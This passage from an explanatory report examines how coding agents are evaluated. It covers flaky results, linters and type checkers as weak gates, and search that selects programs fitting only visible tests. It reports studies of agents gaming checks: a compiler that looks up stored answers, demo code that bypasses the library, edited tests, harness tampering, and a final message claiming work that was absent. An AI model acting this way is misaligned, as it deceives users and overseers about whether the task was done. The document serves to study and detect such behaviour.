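| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
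| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

The measured figures are much closer together because the tasks differ in difficulty. Multiplying out an average success rate therefore exaggerates both the agent's unreliability and the benefit of retries.

Averages also hide how many individual verdicts change. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100 across five runs, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took*, a blog post from a company that sells evaluation software, compares two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%, but 53 of the 500 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. The model solved 66.4% of the tasks in both runs and 77% in at least one.

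Results still varied between runs when Bjarnason and colleagues turned off random word choice by setting the temperature to zero, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Across their 12 set-ups, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that, at typical variation, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent.

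A changed verdict doesn't show whether the agent wrote a different patch or the tests gave a different result on equally good work. LayerLens concedes that it can't tell the two apart from its records. A team that saves every patch can find out by rerunning the tests on them. If the verdict on the same patch changes, the tests, their environment or the patched code is unstable.

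## Linters, type checkers and builds as gates

Linters, type checkers and builds are convenient gates because they run quickly, are rarely flaky and come ready-made, whereas somebody has to write a test for each new behaviour. But passing them is much weaker evidence that the agent did the task than passing tests is.

A successful build shows that the code compiles and that the build tool found the libraries it needs. A clean type check shows that the declared types agree, and a clean linter report shows that the code contains none of the patterns on the linter's list. None of these checks compares the code with the user's request. The original, faulty `parse_date` can pass all three, so an agent can pass them without changing anything.

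A type error is still good evidence that something is wrong. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a benchmark for code generation in many languages, ran TypeScript programs from OpenAI's early Codex model without checking their types first. The share that passed the tests did not change significantly, so the type checker had rejected few correct programs ($t$ in the success formula was close to 1). But a type checker can also accept most incorrect programs ($f$ close to 1) if most of the agent's mistakes are in what the code does.

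### One type error, four ways to clear it

Suppose the agent's first patch to the date function returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when a date does not exist. The user had asked for an error. (The code for dates like `2026-04-03` is left out here.)

```
def parse_date(text: str) -> date | None:
    try:
        return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y").date()
    except ValueError:
        return None

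def days_left(text: str) -> int:
    return (parse_date(text) - date.today()).days
```

The type checker reports an error in `days_left`, because Python can't subtract a date from `None`. The agent can clear the error in at least four ways.

| Method | Edit | Result of `days_left("31/02/2026")` |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Mend the cause | Remove the `try` and `except` lines and declare the return type as `date` | An error about the invalid date |
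| Widen the type | Declare the return type as `Any`, which the checker accepts everywhere | A crash at the subtraction |
| Swallow the exception | Return today's date instead of `None` and declare the return type as `date` | 0 |
| Suppress the rule | Add the comment `# type: ignore` to the subtraction line | A crash at the subtraction |

The type checker reports no errors after any of these edits, but a maintainer would care which one the agent made. Returning today's date is probably the worst, because the program continues with a wrong date and shows no error. Declaring `Any` stops the checker from examining how callers use the result. The suppression comment also hides the fault, but a maintainer can search for it. Only the first version would pass the unit test for `31/02/2026`, and that test exists only because somebody thought to write it.

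Suppression is sometimes the right response, since linters often warn about harmless code. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that classifies a warning from the analyser SonarQube, then fixes or suppresses it. The prompt favours a comment that hides all warnings on one line over an annotation that hides warnings from one rule throughout a method or class. The annotation could also hide warnings about code added later.

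Human programmers widen types too. *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022) found that 305 TypeScript projects on GitHub used `any` about once per 100 lines on average. Projects that used it more had slightly more code smells (signs of poor design), with a correlation of 0.26, but not a significantly higher share of bug-fixing commits. So a single `any` in an agent's patch is weak evidence of a problem.

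### When static-analysis feedback helps

Feeding warnings back to a model reduces them. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 470 Python tasks and up to ten rounds to revise each program. The prompts marked problems found by Bandit, a security scanner, or Pylint, a linter. In the best set-ups, the share of programs with security warnings fell from over 40% to about 13%, the share with readability warnings from over 80% to 11%, and the share with reliability warnings from over 50% to 11%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by about ten percentage points, to around 47%.

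However, the tools that guided the revisions also measured the improvement. In one example from the paper, Bandit had warned about a function that counts the rows in an SQLite table, because it built its query by pasting in the table's name, which can let an attacker insert commands. GPT-4o replaced the name with a `?` placeholder, and Blyth and colleagues count the issue as resolved. But SQLite accepts placeholders only for values, not table names, so the new query fails every time. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns `None`.

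The harness ran tests and never replaced a program that passed them with one that failed. But if both versions failed, it kept the one with the less serious warnings. More than 60% of the initial programs failed their tests, so for many programs the choice could depend on the static checks alone.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) describe a method called Steering, one of several in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. The harness runs the scanner Semgrep as the model completes each line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The researchers measured security separately from the scanner's alerts.

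This was tested on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, but the share that worked and were secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Across four scanner-guided methods and three models, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, while the share of working and secure programs rose significantly in only two.

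These figures are approximate because a model judge classified the RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure. Two human experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, and the judge's verdict matched theirs on 28 of those 33. Some of the gain may come from revision itself. When DeepSeek criticised and rewrote its own code without a scanner, it reached 63.5%. That method used 18.3 times as many output tokens as writing the program once, compared with 1.7 times for Steering.

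Clean scans can also provide almost no evidence of security. On a second set of tasks, SecEvalPlus, 62% of DeepSeek's working programs failed a security test, and the scanners flagged only about 4% of those insecure programs. The published figures imply that 38.0% of all working programs were secure, compared with 38.5% of those with clean scans.

Feedback worked best when the model could make the repair. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one is a small, local change. DeepSeek solved the problem in 30 of the 99 cases where the parser triggered an alert, and broke a working program in two of them. Removing `eval`, which runs text as code, often means restructuring the program. DeepSeek removed it in 21 of 33 cases without breaking any programs, while the older Qwen2.5-72B removed it in two of 63 and broke 23.

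### When repeated revision adds vulnerabilities

Revision can also add vulnerabilities to secure code. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The average number of vulnerabilities of any severity per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

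Prompts asking for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, while prompts asking for better security led to 38. GPT-4o received no scanner reports, so the experiment shows the risk of repeated revision but doesn't test scanning as a gate.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested gates by taking 24 small Python and Java programs through ten rounds of changes, with a gate that could reject each change. Semgrep counted the visible vulnerabilities, and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked for security faults outside Semgrep's rules. The table gives the results for GPT-5-Nano.

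| Gate | Runs that ended with more serious Semgrep findings | Runs that ended with more hidden security faults |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% |

In one case, when asked to optimise performance, the model replaced specific exception handling with an empty `except` block. In another, when asked to simplify the code, it deleted a function that validated user input. Semgrep flagged neither change.

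Chen and colleagues suggest that the Semgrep gate made hidden faults more common because the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. Their figures don't support this, since the total amount of code changed was almost the same with the gate (71,348 lines) as without it (71,998). The increase could also be chance, since hidden faults appeared in 20 of 96 runs with the gate and 12 of 96 without it. It is safer to conclude that the gate removed the faults Semgrep could detect and did not reduce the others.

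A repair can break another rule that the same scanner checks. Agyekum and Santos studied repair loops for Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure, in *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026). In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, the scanner Checkov reported a failure on a rule that had passed in the previous round. The figure is 3.3% when counting only rules that went from all passes to all failures.

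The researchers consider the strict count's 3.3% the defensible rate, but it leaves out real losses. If a revision leaves one of two encrypted storage buckets unencrypted, the strict count ignores it. The loose count includes a rule that had been failing on the same bucket all along. The true rate is probably between the two. Earlier studies of these loops could not have detected such losses because they reported only the best result so far, which can't fall.

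### How common masking and suppression are

There is little direct evidence on how often agents clear a warning by suppressing it instead of fixing the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) classified the revisions to 214 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Its "style" category includes all changes that address linter warnings, so the totals don't show how many warnings were fixed and how many were suppressed.

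It is equally hard to count how often agents loosen configuration. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) reports that 8,031 of 33,596 agent-written pull requests (24%) changed YAML files, which many projects use to define their automatic builds and tests. Agents therefore often have the opportunity to loosen a gate. But YAML files hold many other settings, and a change to a build file can also tighten a gate.

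The figures for error handling are a little better. *AIRA* (2026), an audit method for AI-generated code, found 61 exception-handling problems in code attributed to AI and 43 in a human comparison group. It describes such counts as directional rather than precise, and a few files can dominate them. One file accounted for 22 of the 32 most serious findings in the TypeScript part of the human group. In the GPT-4o experiment, revisions added catch-all exception handlers 131 times but also removed others, and these handlers did not become more common overall.

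The largest dataset comes from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. According to ITWeb, a South African technology news site, GitClear's June 2026 report analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found a 47% rise in error-masking constructs. ITWeb does not say which constructs were counted or how much of the code came from AI tools. AI use grew over the same years, but other things that affect error handling, such as the mix of projects and languages, may also have changed, so the data don't show that AI caused the rise. GitClear also has a commercial interest in showing that code quality needs measuring.

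### Why several gates can miss the same fault

Adding gates helps most when each one catches faults that the others miss. Suppose an agent writes 100 wrong patches. Fifty have a type error or a pattern the linter flags, and the other fifty pass both checks but do the wrong thing. If the harness discards every patch that fails either check, those other fifty still get through.

Now suppose the harness sends the failing patches back for repair, and the agent fixes half of them and masks the fault in the rest. This leaves 25 correct patches, but 75 wrong ones pass because the linter can no longer detect the masked faults. A second linter won't help unless its rules detect the masking.

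Tests could catch the wrong behaviour, but they often don't run error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined the lines that agents added to Python and Java projects, and found that tests missed 81% of the 1,356 Python lines in try-catch blocks and 86% of the Java lines, of which there were only 43. So when an agent swallows an exception to satisfy a type checker, the tests often don't run that code.

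Adding a gate can also mean rejecting more good work. If three gates each reject 5% of correct patches for unrelated reasons, together they reject 14%. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5-Nano completed 72% of the requested changes with their basic gates and 66% after they added one that protects security-critical code. Their full system, which also passed on lessons from rejected attempts, raised completion to 77%, and only 2.1% of its runs ended with more hidden security faults. That is much better than combining tests and Semgrep, probably because the added gate covered what those two missed.

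Gates can also contradict the task. BaxBench, the third set of tasks that Lunghi and colleagues used, requires web servers to listen on `0.0.0.0` so that other machines can reach them, but a Semgrep rule flags that address as risky. The prompt told the models to put the task first, yet they removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases. With DeepSeek, the share of working applications fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share of vulnerable applications also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because attackers couldn't reach the servers either.

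If a harness uses both this Semgrep rule and BaxBench's functional tests as gates, an agent can pass only by suppressing the rule or disguising the address. The best patch available is then a suppression comment that gives the reason.

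## How search over many attempts selects programs that fit only the tests

A harness can select a program that games its tests even if no agent tried to write one. Suppose an agent builds a small database many times, trying each time to do it well. Nine attempts in ten produce a program with a sound design and some unfinished features. It passes 80% of the tests the harness uses for selection and 75% of a held-out set that combines the features. One attempt in ten produces a patchwork program, with separate code for each feature, that passes 95% of the harness's tests but only 40% of the held-out ones. A harness that keeps the highest-scoring program will keep a patchwork one whenever any attempt produces one.

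| Attempts | Chance of keeping a patchwork program | Average score on the harness's tests | Average score on the held-out tests |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 10% | 82% | 72% |
| 10 | 65% | 90% | 52% |
| 50 | 99% | 95% | 40% |

The agent writes the same mix of programs throughout, so the decline in the last column comes entirely from selection. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls this decline the "overfitting tax".

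### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of difference on large programs. The benchmark comes from Weco AI, a company that builds agents for research and code optimisation. The 30 tasks range from a parser for the data format JSON, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

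For each task, the agent gets a written specification, a program skeleton and a set of visible tests that it can run while it works. Each visible test covers one feature. The agent never sees the held-out tests, which mostly combine those features. For a SQL database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a held-out test can require all three in one query. A task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests on average.

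The researchers score each program by the difference between its two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

They call this the reward hacking gap, after the usual machine learning term for gaming a score. They made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. In most settings, the visible scores ended close to 100%, while the held-out scores varied widely.

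### The three outer loops

Each agent worked inside an outer loop that decided which version of the program to revise next and which one to return.

The first loop, AIDE, is a tree search. *MLE-World* (2026) describes AIDE on machine-learning tasks as drafting a few programs, repairing the ones that crash, and otherwise making one change at a time to the program with the best score so far. It then submits the program with the highest score. In SpecBench, the agent sees the chain of versions that led to the current best program, but not the other branches.

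The second loop, Linear, comes from Huntley's Ralph. The agent revises one program repeatedly, and the loop returns the last version, whatever its score. The third, Autoresearch, comes from a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It also revises a single program but keeps the version with the best visible score. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), people who scaled up Karpathy's loop named overfitting to the score as its main weakness.

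Search of this kind can work well when the score is a fair sample of the real goal. *AIDE* (2025) reports that its agent, using OpenAI's o1-preview, earned medals in 16.9% of the 75 data-science competitions in MLE-bench, which are graded on hidden data. That was nearly four times the rate of the next-best agent.

### A compiler made of stored answers

One SpecBench task is to write a compiler for the C programming language, with 46 visible tests and 299 held-out tests. In one AIDE run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed about half of the visible tests. Later in the same run, it instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing C compiler on the same machine, and saved the outputs in a table. The new "compiler" computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program it receives, looks it up in the table, and produces code that prints the stored output.

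| Program | Lines | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Stored answers | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE selected the table of answers because it compares candidates only by their visible scores. Codex, the agent, wrote the table, so it is partly responsible. But the search already had a partly working compiler and discarded it for the table, which can't compile anything new. Choosing between the two at random would have given a better expected result on the held-out tests.

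Other searches have had similar results. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a second C compiler that used stored answers. Unrelated agents produced it, and it scored 1,247 points, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search for better agent harnesses found a variant with a perfect score on 30 security tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original harness. The perfect score was an artefact, because the search accepted variants based on the same tasks it was optimising for.

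### Features that work only on their own

The SQL database task shows a more common failure. Agents often wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns exist and which table each came from. In one example, a query joins an employees table to a departments table, groups the result by a column from the joined table, and filters the groups. The query fails because the grouping code can't find the column the join added. This program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points, but one or two awkward tests can't explain a 65-point gap.

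Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate. An agent can easily end up with such a program by fixing one failing feature test after another. Selection then makes the program hard to replace, because it already scores 100% on the visible tests and a well-designed database can't score higher. Moving to a shared design would probably also break some visible tests for a while, and a loop that keeps the best-scoring version would reject those intermediate versions.

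Selection can't explain the whole gap, though. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three loops, including Linear, which never chooses among versions. For that agent, most of the gap must have come from something other than the outer loop's choice of version, such as repeated revision against the visible tests or the difficulty of the held-out ones.

### How search differs from independent attempts

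The false-pass rate stays the same across independent attempts at a task, but it can rise when a search builds on earlier high scorers. Suppose that in the opening example, a score of at least 90% on the harness's tests counts as a pass. None of the programs is fully correct, so the false-pass rate is the share that are patchwork. With independent attempts, that rate is 10% on every attempt. Suppose instead that a search always revises the highest scorer, that one in ten revisions of a sound program turns it into patchwork, and that no revision makes a patchwork program sound again. The false-pass rate is then 10% until the first patchwork program appears and 100% afterward.

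After 50 attempts, both procedures will almost certainly return a patchwork program. But if the team saved every candidate, a better check could still find about 45 sound programs among the independent attempts, compared with about nine from the search.

When an automated research system wrongly accepts a change, the error becomes the baseline for generating and judging later candidates, an effect *AutoLR* (2026) calls the "KEEP ratchet". *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the population. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when a model could rewrite whole files than when it could only make small edits.

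The choice of search strategy may matter less in practice than the example suggests. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared several strategies on machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours for each. The largest difference was between independent best-of-n and UCB1, a search rule that balances promising branches against less explored ones. UCB1 scored 2.71 percentile points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 6.60, so the true difference could be zero.

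*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench in which researchers picked each final submission by its hidden test score instead of its validation score, the one the search could see. With the same candidates, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. Better selection could have gained at most this much there, because picking by test score also picks up luck on the test data.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tries to explain the opposite result, that agents in ordinary machine-learning research can reuse a validation set many times and still show only a small gap between validation scores and performance on new data. In that setting, the validation data and the real cases come from the same distribution, so a model is overrated only if it happens to fit the quirks of one sample. SpecBench's visible tests leave out combinations of features, so a program needs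 no luck to score 100% on them and fail the held-out tests. Most project test suites are probably closer to SpecBench's, since nobody draws unit tests at random from what users do.

### Larger programs

Zhao and colleagues found that the gap grew with the length of the reference solution. The 90th percentile across all runs, the gap that only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the operating system kernel. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21), so it is a poor guide to the gap on any single task.

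The researchers attribute the trend to interactions between features, which multiply much faster than feature tests. In their benchmark, the short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. This is a drop from about ten tests per 1,000 lines to about one, so the trend could come from having fewer tests per line as much as from length. Programming language could also play a role, since most of the short tasks are in Python and the long ones are in C or Go.

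### Stronger models and longer searches

Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores. Visible scores were nearly the same for every model, but held-out scores were much lower for models that did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This fits the finding that, on short Python problems, weaker models' passing programs are more often wrong. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.6 each ran in their own company's agent. A smaller gap can still be large, as it was for Claude Code.

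Longer searches had mixed effects. The average gap across the middle half of the runs never reached zero. It rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter under Autoresearch. In the worst tenth of runs, the gaps stayed high and often grew. The best loop depended on the agent. With Codex, AIDE had the highest held-out scores and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap and the other two loops did better.

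The held-out score is a better guide than the gap to whether more search helped, because the gap can grow while the program improves. If a program goes from 20% visible and 15% held-out to 90% and 60%, its gap grows from 5 points to 30, even though it passes four times as many held-out tests. A program that fails every test has no gap, and some of the AIDE runs on the C compiler ended that way.

An earlier study by the same team found a clearer rise. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster on its own but did not speed up the training of a full model. The share of such results rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Part of this rise may come from the definition, because a task can't count as reward hacking until the agent achieves some visible speedup, and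 more tasks reach that point as the search continues.

Weco AI has an interest in these comparisons because it develops AIDE. Three of the four SpecBench authors also wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version as the company's production agent. SpecBench concludes that the search algorithm affects reward hacking less than the model does. This conclusion favors Weco, which makes a search algorithm, but SpecBench's most damaging example is an AIDE run.

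Srikanth and colleagues also give some evidence that selection can reduce gaming. They let an agent rewrite its own code and kept a rewrite only if it improved scores on data that the rewritten agent never saw. On a separate set of 38 kernel tests, the reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. They had no matching run that selected on visible scores, so the hidden data may not be the reason for the drop.

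### Whether the gap measures gaming

A large gap between the visible and held-out scores shows that the visible score overstates how well the program works, but harder held-out tests could also cause a gap. Zhao and colleagues reply that the held-out tests add no new requirements. The specification already says that the features must work together, and the reference solution for each task passes both the visible and held-out tests. A program that fully met the specification would therefore have no gap.

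That is true, but it doesn't separate gaming from honest failure. A programmer who tries to build the whole database but finds the combinations of features too difficult will also leave a gap. The researchers accept that difficulty plays a part, since on several tasks the gap barely changed when agents could see tests that combined features.

A comparison with another compiler, Claude's C Compiler, shows how large the gap between visible and held-out tests can be without any gaming of the visible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler's 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it on a separate suite of over 900 C programs and did not use SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

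Almost all of that gap came from 61 held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. These tests don't combine features. They make up a fifth of the held-out set, so an otherwise perfect compiler that never rejects anything would show a gap of about 20 points. The 10-point gap of the genuine 7,900-line compiler could have the same cause. But the median gap for AIDE runs on this task was 55 points, which is too large for missing error checks alone to explain.

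The researchers also read a sample of the programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, isolated features, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare, while isolated features and missed edge cases were much more common. So the gap mostly reflects incomplete programs that passed the visible tests, and calling it "reward hacking" is misleading if the term implies intent. The practical result for the user is similar, because the loop stops with a high score and a database that can't answer ordinary queries.

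Reading the code is probably a better way to find out whether an agent cheated than running more tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat and checked several detection methods against human review. A model judge caught the clear cases well, and held-out tests improved detection very little.

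## Agents that work toward the check

A search can end with a program that fits only its tests even if the agent wrote every version in good faith. An agent that can run the tests while it works can also use the results to decide what to build.

### A table that worked only in the demo

In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two agents the same large task with and without access to the tests. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original uses the web framework React, and the new version had to use another framework, Angular. The agents had to produce a library of parts that other programmers could use in their own applications, and monolithic demos were not allowed. The original code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification, so the agents could look up exactly how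 the table should behave.

The 222 tests operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests run on a demo page that is supposed to use the library.

Both agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests, which the researchers ran afterwards. In the other 12, the agents could run the tests at any time but saw only their names and results, not their code. For half of those 12, the instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. The other half had looser instructions without that warning.

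| Condition (three runs per agent) | Tests passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Runs with a dead or missing library part |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No access | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

For the last column, the researchers audited four features of the table (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) to see whether the demo used the library's code or its own for each. In seven of the 12 runs with access, the demo had its own code for at least one feature. In 12 cases the library also contained the feature, but the demo never called it. In another eight cases the library had no working version of the feature.

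In the most extreme run, GPT-5.5 put everything into one 1,758-line file and wrote no library. Its final message still listed standalone table parts and a perfect test result.

To confirm that the dead code was dead, the researchers used a *no-op ablation*, in which they replaced a library function with one that does nothing and reran the tests. In one run each, Claude and GPT-5.5 had built a table that passed all 29 resizing tests. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing function, Claude's table passed only 17, but GPT-5.5's still passed all 29 because its demo resized the columns with separate code. Disabling any of the 12 dead parts left the test scores unchanged, while disabling any of the three working parts used for comparison lowered them.

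In the run that scored 161, GPT-5.5 had access to the tests but never ran them. It opened the test tool's help text once and finished in about nine minutes. It delivered a real library, with a score typical of the runs without access. Access to the tests therefore wasn't enough to cause the problem, though one run is little evidence of what did cause it.

Running the tests clearly improved the table's behaviour. Without them, the agents missed 33 to 74 of the 222 tested behaviours, because they checked their work with unit tests that barely covered clicking and dragging. Someone who only wanted a working table would prefer the runs with access to the tests. But a colleague who imported the library from one of the seven bad runs would get code the tests had never run, or find a part missing.

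Some losses also appeared in runs where the demo did use the library. In its three runs without access, Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of unit tests and included the file needed to publish the library. It did neither in any of its six runs with access.

The comparison has weaknesses besides the small sample. None of the agents without access delivered a demo, so the researchers wrote one for each of those libraries and connected it to the library's code. Those runs could therefore have missing parts but not dead ones. The two sets of instructions also differed in several ways, so the rise from two bad runs to five can't be attributed to the warning alone. All 18 runs tested one company's agent on one task, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

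### Why the researchers don't call it reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means exploiting a flaw in a score. Ma and colleagues argue that their tests had no such flaw, because a correct library passes all 222, the agents couldn't read the test code, and nobody told the agents that passing was the goal. They call the behaviour "building to the test" instead of reward hacking, and say the problem is what passing the tests doesn't establish, even when the pass is honest.

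The distinction makes the tests look slightly better than they were. They checked what the table did but not where the code was, and the task was about both. If gaming means passing a check in a way that doesn't serve the check's purpose, these seven runs count as gaming, whatever the agents intended.

The study doesn't establish whether the agents intended this. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. The agents' closing messages describe complete libraries, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't notice what was missing, since an agent that did notice could write the same message. Explicit instructions didn't reliably prevent the problem, as both GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests and had the warning had three dead parts.

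### Cruder ways to pass

Other forms of gaming are easier to recognise. In *special-casing*, the program checks for a tested input and returns the expected answer without computing it. The compiler that looked up stored answers did this for a whole test suite. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also describes programs that recorded earlier calls so that they could return different answers to the same input.

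A partial solution can look much like special-casing. A program might compute the answer for small inputs and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. *EvilGenie* calls such programs heuristic solutions and doesn't count them as reward hacking, since they could be an honest best effort.

An agent can also *change the check*. It might delete a failing test, edit the expected result, or alter a setting that controls which tests run. If the check is static, the agent might suppress a lint warning without fixing the code. But some edits to tests are necessary. If a project's old tests expect `03/04/2026` to mean 4 March, an agent that makes the date function read the day first has to change them. Deleting a test file can also be harmless. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, Google's Gemini CLI sometimes did so, but only after writing a correct solution. It probably deleted the files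 because its training had taught it to clean up temporary files.

The remaining group is *reading answers left in the environment*. The project's history may contain a later fix, a file may hold the expected outputs, or the original repair may be online. Unlike a special-cased program, a copied fix can be correct, so even a thorough held-out test would accept it. Passing is then weak evidence that the agent is good at repairing code, as with the security fixes that agents copied.

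In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team counted such behaviour in one of its models' runs on software tasks. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories and disabled network access where a task didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
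| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with pass rates below the 60.0% average. Agents may resort to them mainly on tasks they find hard, or the protections may have made them useless. Retrieving the solution was the clearest exception, with a pass rate 12 points above average.

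### How often agents do it

Published rates of gaming vary widely, mostly because the studies count different things. In *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small coding model from Microsoft Research, a search for suspicious patterns, such as edits to test files, flagged 21.3% of the runs. When three language models reviewed the flagged runs, at least two of them confirmed an attempt to game the tests in only 2.5%.

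| Source | What counts | Rate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Zhong and colleagues | Any pass on a task whose tests contradict its description | GPT-5: 76% and 54% on two sets of real software issues, 2.9% on one set of short problems |
| *EvilGenie* | Special-casing, or changing the tests other than by deleting the file | Codex 0.7%, Claude Code 2.1% and Gemini CLI 0.7% on 145 clear problems; 44%, 33% and 22% on nine ambiguous ones |
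| *The Verification Horizon* | Any run that a monitor flags for shortcuts, whether or not it passes | 38% on average over three benchmarks, for a model trained without the monitor |
| Kim and colleagues | An attempt that most of three model judges confirm | 2.5%, none successful |

The highest figures come from tasks designed so that no honest solution can pass. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter the tests for tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The researchers instructed the agents to follow the task description and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions. They discarded altered SWE-bench tasks that either the original fix or an empty patch could pass.

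GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. These figures overstate how often it would game ordinary tasks, where an honest solution is available. However, OpenAI's audits showed that tasks with faulty tests aren't rare. If a harness reruns an agent on a task with contradictory tests until an attempt passes, that attempt must have gamed the tests, so the check's precision is zero however many attempts are allowed. If 2.9% of attempts game the tests, as with GPT-5 on the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, and attempts are independent, the chance of a gamed pass is 25% within ten attempts and 77% within fifty.

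*EvilGenie* found a similar contrast without altering any tests. Its 154 problems also come from LiveCodeBench, and nine are ambiguous, usually because several answers are right but the tests accept only one. Codex special-cased the tests on four of the nine ambiguous problems, compared with one of the 145 clear ones. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but all three agents had much higher rates on the ambiguous problems.

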